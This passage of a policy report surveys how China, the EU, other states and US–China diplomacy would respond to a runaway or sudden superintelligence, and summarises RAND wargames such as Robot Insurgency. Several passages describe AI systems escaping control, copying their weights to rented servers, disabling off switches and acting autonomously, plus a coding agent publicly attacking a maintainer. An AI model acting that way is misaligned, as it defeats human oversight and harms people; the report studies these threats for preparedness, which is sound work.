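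Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe a new appendix to the framework that puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. The appendix calls for a control system that leaves the final decision to people at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the framework suggests "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control". A bilingual glossary from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre, draws partly on the framework and also calls for developers to test their models regularly for signs of loss of control.

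A one-click switch would help against a model misbehaving in its developer's own data centre, but not against a copy the developer had lost track of. A very capable model might also disable the switch before anyone used it. Even if the switch worked, someone would have to be willing to press it, probably an engineer at the company who knew that a false alarm could cost the company a fortune.

The framework is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn it into binding standards and rules faster than the United States does with similar guidance. TC260 drafted a list of supporting standards four months after the first version, and some, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in effect. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. The grade would depend partly on a system's level of intelligence, so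 it could eventually trigger emergency measures. Sheehan and Singer also warn against reading too much into the passages on extreme danger. The framework covers nearly 30 risks, political content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and Beijing still gives development more weight than safety.

In September 2025, TC260 also issued an emergency response guide for generative AI services, the closest Chinese equivalent to the playbook from America's cybersecurity agency. It is meant to help service providers and others handle incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide covers four phases, from preparing a response to reviewing it afterward. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that it sorts incidents into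 ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks. Companies rank severity partly by the importance of the services and data affected and partly by business losses. These criteria work well for a chatbot that criminals have tampered with, but a company could rank the escape of a very dangerous unreleased model low, because the model serves no public users and its escape might cause no business losses at first.

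The authorities had a small test in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues recount that CNCERT warned that the agent might misread instructions and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance advised organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut down anything risky. The authorities responded quickly to software that acted in ways its users did not intend, but OpenClaw did not resist removal, and the regulators were giving orders to organisations already under state control.

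### A proposal to set thresholds in advance

Zhang's team studied how China could use its emergency system to prevent AI catastrophes, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help or a model escaping and gathering resources for itself. They compared Chinese rules with the EU's code of practice, state laws in California and New York, and the policies of leading AI companies.

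China already requires developers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and register their models, but the tests mainly cover dangers other than superintelligence. A national standard of April 2025 lists 31 risks, covering banned content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, individual rights and unreliable answers. A February 2024 draft from the standards committee TC260 went further, telling developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including models that replicate themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons.

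The team's remedy is to require developers to adopt frontier safety policies, in which a company states beforehand which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a company might set a threshold at a model's ability to copy itself to another server without help. If a new model could do this, the company would have to keep it off the internet until better controls were ready. The regulator would register a model only if its developer had such a policy and the model passed tests for catastrophic risks. Each policy would also need several thresholds beyond the current model's abilities, so that the company planned safeguards before it needed them.

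This would give China a much clearer trigger than it has now. But developers register a model only when they want to offer it to the public, so the trigger would miss models kept for internal research. Executive Order 14409 has the same weakness. The paper lists two other limits. A safety policy works best against dangers someone has thought to test for, and it leaves most of the response and recovery phases to other measures.

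The study suggests some emergency measures. Cloud companies could watch for rogue copies and cut off the hardware a runaway model needs, developers could suspend access to it, and companies and agencies could run regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses. These ideas are sensible, but the study does not say which Chinese agency would order a cloud company to act. It states that its focus is more on prevention than on emergency response.

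The case for making such policies compulsory is strong, because companies have often neglected voluntary ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, three Chinese companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but neither they nor several foreign signatories had done so when the study appeared. The consultancy Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers and found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. Even companies with detailed policies can change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

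### The Chinese military

Outsiders know very little about how the Chinese military would respond to a sudden superintelligence. The People's Liberation Army does not publish its contingency plans, and China has no public counterpart to the GAO's audits or to the law that required the Pentagon to set up a committee on AGI. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare", meaning the use of AI and similar technologies in combat, as on the horizon. Like most American military documents on AI, it was about using the technology against human opponents.

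Under the 2025 emergency plan, specialised military units train for civilian rescue work and join it as a shock force. If the government formed a national command for an AI emergency, officers could sit on it from the start, but the plan does not specify what they would advise. The plan covers emergencies inside China, so it does not show how the armed forces would react to an American breakthrough, the case in which a secret military plan would matter most to other countries.

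### Incident reports under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. The act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, so its drafters had part of the scenario in mind. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. This could give officials some warning before a model is finished, though the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

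The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. This definition, like one clause in California's law, does not cover a model that copies itself but does no other harm.

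The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, fills part of that gap. According to Zhang and colleagues, it gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Such a breach includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, so a developer that followed the code would have to report an escape even if nobody was hurt. A program spreading between cloud providers could make thousands of copies in five days, although that deadline is short by regulatory standards.

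Loss of control is also one of four dangers that developers must assess under the code. They must divide the risk into tiers, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. These estimates could give the EU advance notice of a sudden jump in capabilities, but they would come from developers, who are often surprised by their own models. The code is also voluntary, though a company that does not sign it must show in another way that it meets the act's requirements.

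### What the Commission can do with a report

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a danger that the developer has not reported. Britain's AI Security Institute does not have comparable powers.

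Withdrawing a model from the market, a remedy for dangerous products, would stop European customers from using it but would leave the original running in a data centre in Ohio. If the model had escaped to rented servers in Frankfurt, the copies there would keep running even if its developer fully obeyed the Commission. German police or cybersecurity officials would have to deal with them under German law, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The act would probably not cover a model that a company never offered in Europe and used only for its own research elsewhere.

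Article 73 of the act, which covers "high-risk" systems such as some of the software that runs power grids, comes closer to specifying what officials should do. Providers of these systems must report serious incidents to a national authority, which then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Zhang and colleagues mention Article 73 as an existing channel for rapid reporting, but it probably has little effect yet. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 73 is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could disagree about whether it formally took effect in August. Either way, few providers will have anything to report until the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply. Article 73 would also cover a frontier model only after somebody had built it into a high-risk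 system.

The table compares what these rules ask of the company with what they ask of the officials who hear from it.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What the recipient must do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national emergency plan | Affected organisations, to local party and government bodies | At once | Start the plan for that type of emergency and pass serious reports upwards |
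| EU AI Act and code, general-purpose models | Developers, to the AI Office | Two days for the worst disruption, five for a serious cyber breach | No fixed step; the Commission may investigate and ask for changes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest incidents | Take appropriate measures within seven days |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Review the reports and publish a yearly summary |

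China's plan is the only one of the four that connects a report directly to an emergency response, because it is an emergency plan and the other rules are mainly for supervising companies. European officials would have to make the connection themselves, so they would need to know whom to call in each capital, and the AI Office would need staff to read incident reports at night. Australia has already had a warning about this, when OpenAI sent its notice of the Medicare breach to a general public inbox.

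If a runaway system did serious damage, European governments would rely on their general crisis arrangements. The Preparedness Union Strategy of March 2025 proposes 30 actions for emergencies of every kind, including an EU crisis hub, regular joint exercises for soldiers and civilian services, and advice that households keep three days of supplies. National ministers can coordinate through the EU's political crisis procedure, which they used during the Covid-19 pandemic. In June 2025 they updated the EU's blueprint for responding to large cyberattacks. As with FEMA's plans, much of this would help people cope with the damage, but up to 27 governments would still have to remove the system from the computers, and a copy that survived in one country could spread back to the others.

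### South Korea, Japan, Singapore and NATO

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. Developers whose models exceed it must assess the models' risks and set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. This is useful because the developer will usually be able to act first, but it leaves the response to the company. Japan's milder 2025 AI law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise the companies involved, but sets no penalties for ignoring the advice.

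Singapore has concentrated on research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) includes a section on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Better assessments would help governments decide when to act, since the thresholds in present laws depend on computing power or on harm that has already happened. But the document is a research agenda and doesn't assign responsibilities in an emergency.

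NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 is mainly about helping the allies adopt AI responsibly. In a crisis, they would probably look first to the alliance's founding treaty. Article 5 commits them to help a member that suffers an armed attack, and since 2014 they have agreed that a cyberattack could qualify. Article 5 would cover a rival state's use of a superintelligence against an ally, but it would be harder to apply to a system that nobody controlled, because collective defence assumes an attacker the allies can identify and deter. Article 4 would be easier to use, since any member that believes its security is under threat can call for consultations without first showing who or what is responsible.

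## Crisis channels between governments

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither government has said who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. Cold War agreements on nuclear accidents were much more specific. The channel would be more useful for dealing with a runaway AI system, which both governments would want to stop, than with a breakthrough that one of them wanted to keep.

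### How a breakthrough could become a crisis

Suppose American intelligence reports that a laboratory in Hangzhou has an AI system that is improving itself far faster than expected. A country that falls behind in ships or missiles can usually build more, but a rival with a superintelligence might be able to cripple the other country's networks and weapons and stop it from ever catching up. Leaders who feared permanent loss would find it dangerous to wait for better evidence, even if they thought the report was probably wrong.

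Asking Beijing might not establish whether the report was true. Chinese officials would probably deny it either way, and they might not know themselves if the company had not told them. Some in Washington would then argue for sabotage, the response described in the doctrine of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If Beijing expected an attack, it would have reason to speed up the project or put its forces on alert.

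The laboratory could agree to stop while the governments talked, but the Americans would struggle to confirm that it had stopped. Satellites might show that a data centre was drawing power, but not whether its chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. The model would be easy to hide, because a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Large numbers of chips are harder to hide, so inspectors could check a ban on huge new training runs more easily than a promise to stop using an existing model.

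If a system escaped, the main danger would be that the other government mistook the system's intrusions for a deliberate attack. A prompt warning could help a great deal, because the sender would want the other government's help and would have little reason to lie about the escape.

### What Washington and Beijing say they agreed

The United States and China held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans raised concerns about misuse of the technology and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Officials discussed AI again shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

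The White House announced the new arrangement on 25 September, at the end of the visit. Its fact sheet, quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), describes a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a "US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange planned by November. The fact sheet also says the two leaders agreed to use the term "SI" instead of "AI".

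The next day, China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue, the November exchange and the channel, but not the change of name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the ministry's reply that China "respects the US side's wording". The ministry itself called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The two governments also describe the agenda differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary listed neither subject, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

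Bessent said either government could use the channel to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. The channel would suit an incident such as a model escaping. It gives neither side a clear way to ask about a breakthrough it suspects the other of hiding, although a diplomat could still raise the question.

Outside experts have suggested incidents that might prompt a message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo proposed sending one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An escaped model could prompt a warning within hours under Triolo's proposal, but officials who concentrated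 on serious harm might wait until somebody was hurt. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

Triolo added that each government would first need its own rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. China already has such rules for many cyber incidents. US companies have no clear federal duty to report an escaped model, so the US government might have nothing to pass on until a company chose to report one.

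It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent had said that Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. At that meeting, Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The governments may count that conversation as the exchange, but neither appears to have announced a separate session by 21 November. China's commerce ministry announced that a new US–China trade board had met by video on 13 November, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported. The lack of a similar announcement about AI suggests that no formal session had happened by 21 November, though technical staff could have met quietly.

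The political conditions are fragile. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists these restrictions among the threats to the two countries' détente. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow. He still thought that talks could build some confidence.

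### The hotline and the nuclear accident agreements

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It was a teleprinter link, and each government promised to keep its end running and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American planes flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken them for an attack.

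A 1971 agreement required each side to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to make every effort to render it harmless. Each side also had to notify the other immediately if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet authorities acknowledged only after Swedish instruments detected radiation. The convention requires governments to name contact points available at all hours.

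| Arrangement | Who uses it | What calls for a message | What the sender must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | The two leaders, through permanently staffed terminals | An emergency, as either leader judges | Nothing fixed |
| Nuclear accidents agreement (1971) | The US and Soviet governments, by hotline if urgent | Unexplained nuclear incidents, alarming signals on warning systems, some planned missile launches | Notify the other side, and try to make its own weapon harmless |
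| Early notification convention (1986) | National contact points and the International Atomic Energy Agency | An accident whose radiation may endanger another country | Give the time, place and nature of the accident, then further data |
| US–China AI channel (2026) | Not public | A "serious" incident, not defined in public | Warn the other side; nothing further is public |

A government giving an AI warning as precise as the nuclear ones might state when a model left its developer's control, what it can do, which networks it has reached, and that nobody ordered it there. The government might also ask the other side to shut down particular servers. But these details are more sensitive than the location of a burning reactor, because a rival could use them to find and copy a valuable model. Triolo told VOA that how long the channel lasted would depend on how the two sides protected such information.

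A crisis channel also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. At the September summit, the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If a runaway model disrupted military networks, officers might need those communications before anyone had identified AI as the cause.

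### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement created no crisis channel or inspections, and each government published its own account of the meeting. In an emergency, it would mainly give each leader some reason to believe that the other side had not let an AI system launch nuclear weapons by itself, but no way to check.

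The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but not the software that detects missiles or advises commanders. If a superintelligence fed false warnings to a president, the president would still formally be in charge, but the superintelligence would have largely determined the decision.

Bessent announced a broader understanding after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording could rule out many autonomous weapons, including some that the Pentagon's directive allows. The second might permit a drone to choose its own target in a small battle. Global Times' account of Xi's remarks includes only the general principle that AI should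 remain under human control, and no joint text appears to be public.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the European Union launched a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. The members, which include Britain, the United States, Japan and Singapore, have tested models together and compared their methods. They later renamed the network to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

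In an emergency, these specialists could help one another judge a frightening claim. If an American company reported that its model could copy itself across the internet, British and Japanese staff could compare the claim with their own test results and advise their ministers. The network cannot order a company to do anything, and China is not a member, so it could not replace a channel between Washington and Beijing.

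Chatham House, a British think tank on international affairs, wants governments to give the network a formal role in crises. It suggests starting with rapid-response teams from allied countries that already share intelligence, much as the World Health Organization convenes doctors from several countries during an outbreak. The teams would help diagnose the threat and coordinate the response. This is probably the quickest way to build an international team, because the experts already know one another, but people hired to evaluate models would need training and night shifts before they could run an emergency service.

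### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House also argues that governments should draft international agreements before a crisis, so that they do not have to negotiate from nothing during one. Officials would agree on the text and leave signing it, or bringing it into force, until later. For a runaway model, such a draft could list national contacts and commit each government to disconnecting copies of the model on its territory.

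The proposal sets three conditions for a useful draft. Governments must already agree on its core, including the main obligations, the technical language and how they would handle compliance. The draft must come in parts that governments can adapt to the crisis they face. Existing bodies must be ready to enforce it. International organisations could prepare some procedures without a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

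The main precedent for drafting an agreement in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. American officials had a draft ready years before other governments were willing to agree, and this sped up the final deal. But the negotiators faced a slow environmental problem, so Kigali is weak evidence that such a draft would work within days.

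Chatham House draws further lessons from three crises. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators gave technical experts a larger role, and forensic accountants supplied evidence of fraud that supported reform. During the 2017 WannaCry attack, in which malicious software locked computers around the world, specialists in different countries could work together outside normal diplomacy. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments centralised communication between scientists and decision-makers, but disputes over the virus's origin fed political division and conspiracy theories.

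These cases support the claim that governments in a crisis mostly expand what they already have. Even the Financial Stability Board, created in 2009, grew out of a smaller forum founded ten years earlier. The pandemic also shows the limits of written agreements. International health rules already required governments to report a potential emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, yet World Health Organization officials complained privately in January 2020 that China was sharing too little. A government embarrassed by an AI accident or hoping to profit from a breakthrough might be just as reluctant to share information.

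### When to take an incident abroad

Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, try to supply the threshold that the US–China channel lacks. They chose eight criteria from 27 candidates, drawing on AI laws and on practice in fields such as health, finance and nuclear safety. Officials would work through them in order:

1. Did an AI system contribute to the incident?
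2. Does the incident belong to a field that the rules exclude, such as military use?
3. Does it meet a condition for immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern of related incidents?
5. How severe is the harm, on a scale of five levels?
6. Could it spread across borders and need joint containment?
7. Could it cause irreversible harm in other countries?
8. If nobody was harmed, did it expose a weakness that other developers or countries may share?

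The answers lead to escalation, an alert or no action. Escalation mobilises an international response, while an alert passes on information or offers support. A near miss under the eighth criterion can justify an alert.

The third criterion matters most for a sudden superintelligence. It calls for escalation before anyone has confirmed harm if an AI gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if a dangerous model's weights leave the developer's control, or if a system evades its frontier developer's control. The model on rented servers would meet the last condition on Saturday morning, before it had hurt anyone. Officials would not have to establish intent, which they can rarely do in the first hours, so a government could send a warning before it knew whether it faced an accident or an attack.

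The team tried the criteria on ten real incidents. Five led to escalation, including a campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries. Two led to alerts, one of them over a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The other three led to no action. The researchers acknowledge that different assessors might judge the incidents differently. None of the ten involved a frontier developer losing control of its own model, so the exercise provides little evidence of how that trigger would work in practice.

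The researchers favour mandatory reporting, because developers would usually see the danger first but have the least institutional incentive to report it. They also want measurable thresholds, because officials in a hurry cannot easily decide whether an incident breaches a broadly worded legal right. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that loss of control is still not clearly defined. A company and two governments could easily disagree about whether a model had "evaded control" if it had briefly slipped past its monitoring. The framework also does not specify which institution would receive the report and act on it.

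The criteria would not cover the laboratory in Hangzhou if its system obeyed its makers and harmed nobody. The 1971 agreement is a possible precedent for that case, since it required advance notice of some missile launches so that the other side would not misread them. Governments could announce training runs above an agreed size. Each would then have to tell its main rival when a more powerful model might be coming, which neither has publicly offered to do.

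## Simulated crises: who has rehearsed and what happened

Think tanks have run simulated AI crises for hundreds of people, including current and former senior officials. RAND's series is the largest and includes a game in which uncontrolled AI agents attack the United States. Canada's government co-hosted a workshop that explicitly considered a rogue superintelligence. Governments' own best-known exercises have dealt with cyberattacks and pandemics.

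### How RAND's games work

RAND calls its format "The Day After". Its researchers first used it to study nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later "Day After" exercise on attacks against information systems. In the "Day After AGI" version, 10 to 16 players spend two hours as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser.

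An expert briefs the players on an event 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options from their imaginary staff and recommend a course of action to the president. The situation then changes, usually for the worse, and they decide again. At the end, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first decisions. A notetaker records which questions divided the players and which capabilities and playbooks they wanted.

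The games need no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many kinds of people. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by autumn 2025, totaling more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of simulations.

### Robot Insurgency

The game closest to a runaway superintelligence scenario is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the game over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents acting on their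 own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

The four groups had 50 seats in total. Seven went to current or former principals (the most senior officials), ten to other current or former government staff, and 33 to analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials, while the third had one official among eleven analysts. The serving officials came from the departments of Defense, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. None were listed from the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA and FEMA.

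In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on who they suspected had launched the attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move quickly to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

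A president could not easily do all of these. Sending forces towards Taiwan would probably end any chance of Chinese engineers helping to contain the agents, and sharing technical details with Beijing would be a serious mistake if Beijing were the attacker. The players also worried about a second attack, and said they would act more aggressively if they didn't know whether one was coming. They might therefore have done something irreversible in the first week, when they knew least.

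They did find some steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would gain time, but the president would still have to decide whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner.

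All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. Officials would have to know which machines were in use, who made them and how to turn them off, and many of the manufacturers are abroad. When players looked for a list of infrastructure to disconnect first, they resorted to Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list has broad categories such as energy and water, so officials could not use it to choose which pumping station to disconnect. Some players suggested building physical off switches into machines, since an AI controlling a machine might disable a software switch. Two groups discussed how such switches might affect security and civil rights.

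In the second turn, players wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over an area and would probably have destroyed equipment the country needed. They also wanted to understand the agents' goals well enough to communicate with them. Players in two groups considered what the public should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck the systems needed for recovery.

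Only one of the four groups pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the world's telecommunications. The omission matters because almost everything the other three proposed required calls to companies, allies and Beijing. If the agents could read or block those calls, the plans might fail before anyone carried them out.

The players said they needed a plan for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, regardless of who had caused the attack. According to Smith and colleagues, they indicated that the United States had neither thought through such a plan nor built the capabilities for it. Some players had held jobs in which they might have seen such a plan, so their view is better evidence than an outsider's. But analysts filled two-thirds of the seats, and anyone who knew of a secret plan could not have mentioned it. The games also took place more than a year before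 Executive Order 14409 and the Super Intelligence Force, so they cannot show whether anyone has thought through a plan since.

### A rival's programme and a company's claim

Two Moonshots covers the other two forms of the event, a breakthrough abroad and one at home. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran the scenario six times and describe it in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In it, American intelligence reports that China's Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a threshold it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

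The players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They wanted the government to be able to check quickly what a system could do, and whether the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage therefore favoured aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

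Since everyone had the same briefing, the disagreement came from what the players already believed about AGI. The response to a real crisis might therefore depend heavily on who was in office. Many players also proposed investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive government data for the AI companies. These steps would help an American company move faster but do little to contain a system that had become dangerous.

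Cyber Surprise begins with the discovery that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that finds and repairs flaws in software. American spies start losing access to Chinese networks as LING MAO fixes the flaws they had used. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, factories and telecoms companies, and disrupt Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. The attacker could instead be an AI that has escaped its operators' control, or a third party exploiting the confusion.

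RAND ran this game six times in 2025, and the players were remarkably willing to escalate, according to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account in the newsletter Faster, Please. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese system, or to use their access to Chinese networks before they lost it. Some raised the possibility of stealing the model. They feared a permanent shift in the balance of power, and several thought this justified the risk of retaliation. But they had little reliable information about LING MAO or the progress of comparable American models.

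This is some of the best available evidence on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It supports the doctrine's claim that a government would be tempted to sabotage a rival's project, but also supports the critics, because the players wanted to attack before they knew what they were attacking. If LING MAO had escaped, sabotage might have deprived Washington of the Chinese cooperation that the Robot Insurgency players considered vital.

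An earlier game suggests that leaders may also try to negotiate. Gruetzemacher (2024) found that players in a role-playing game about an AI race repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold, and that unexpected crises could change the course of the race dramatically. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate RAND game about AGI and relations between states.

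### A virus, lost jobs and unrest

Other RAND games deal with damage that advanced AI could cause while still under human control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to detecting outbreaks early. They disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed biological threats or only made them somewhat worse, and about whether to restrict the models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

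A larger set of 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, covers the Economic Crisis scenario and one called Business and Civil Society. The players included former officials, business leaders and people from civil society in the United States, Europe and Asia. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* reports that in almost every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They also feared that tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help, and that a few AI companies might become powerful enough to resist the government. Their suggestions included having legislators authorise emergency spending in advance, so that payments could start as soon as job losses passed a set level.

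That ties an actual trigger to an actual power, which few of the published security plans do. It would help only if the system obeyed somebody and left the economy functioning. But a government that could keep paying people through an upheaval would be less likely to face civil unrest while it dealt with the original crisis.

The private sector would also have to act. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, earlier research and five of RAND's exercises. It suggests that AI developers and cloud companies set up formal routes for passing warnings upwards, and that smaller firms using AI at least keep a list of where they use it and a way for people to override it. Such lists would have answered one of the players' main questions in the Robot Insurgency games, which was what systems could safely be shut down.

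In Societal Warfare, a game RAND ran seven times, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, first with propaganda and later with physical attacks on AI facilities. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, players had trouble telling protest from foreign interference quickly enough to respond. They also noticed that state and local officials might face these problems first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

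### What the players kept asking for

The table compares what players wanted or discussed in each scenario.

| Scenario | Runs | To understand the threat | To act on it | To work with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Fast attribution; experts who can analyse an AI model | Selective shutdowns, backup systems, secure communications | Companies, allies and a back channel to China |
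| Two Moonshots | 6 | A way to check claims about AGI | Faster decisions; money, energy and data for AI companies | A framework for dealing with AI companies |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Intelligence on Chinese and American models | Playbooks for protecting infrastructure and the economy | Coordination with allies |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Early detection of outbreaks; tracking who has the technology | Ways to deter or restrict those who might misuse AI | A balance between security and open science |
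| Economic Crisis; Business and Civil Society | 26 | Independent tests of frontier models; live data on jobs | Emergency spending authorised in advance | Playbooks for dealing with dominant AI companies; tax coordination abroad |
| Societal Warfare | 7 | Fast attribution | More ways to respond to a mixed campaign | Federal, state and allied coordination |

The most consistent request is for people inside government who can judge an AI system without relying on its developer. Players needed them to identify an attacker, to test a company's claim to have built AGI and to estimate a rival's lead. The Pentagon's trouble filling ten posts in its Responsible AI Division suggests that hiring them will take time. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, a RAND study of AI and cyberattacks by Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), also recommends expanding the government's AI expertise.

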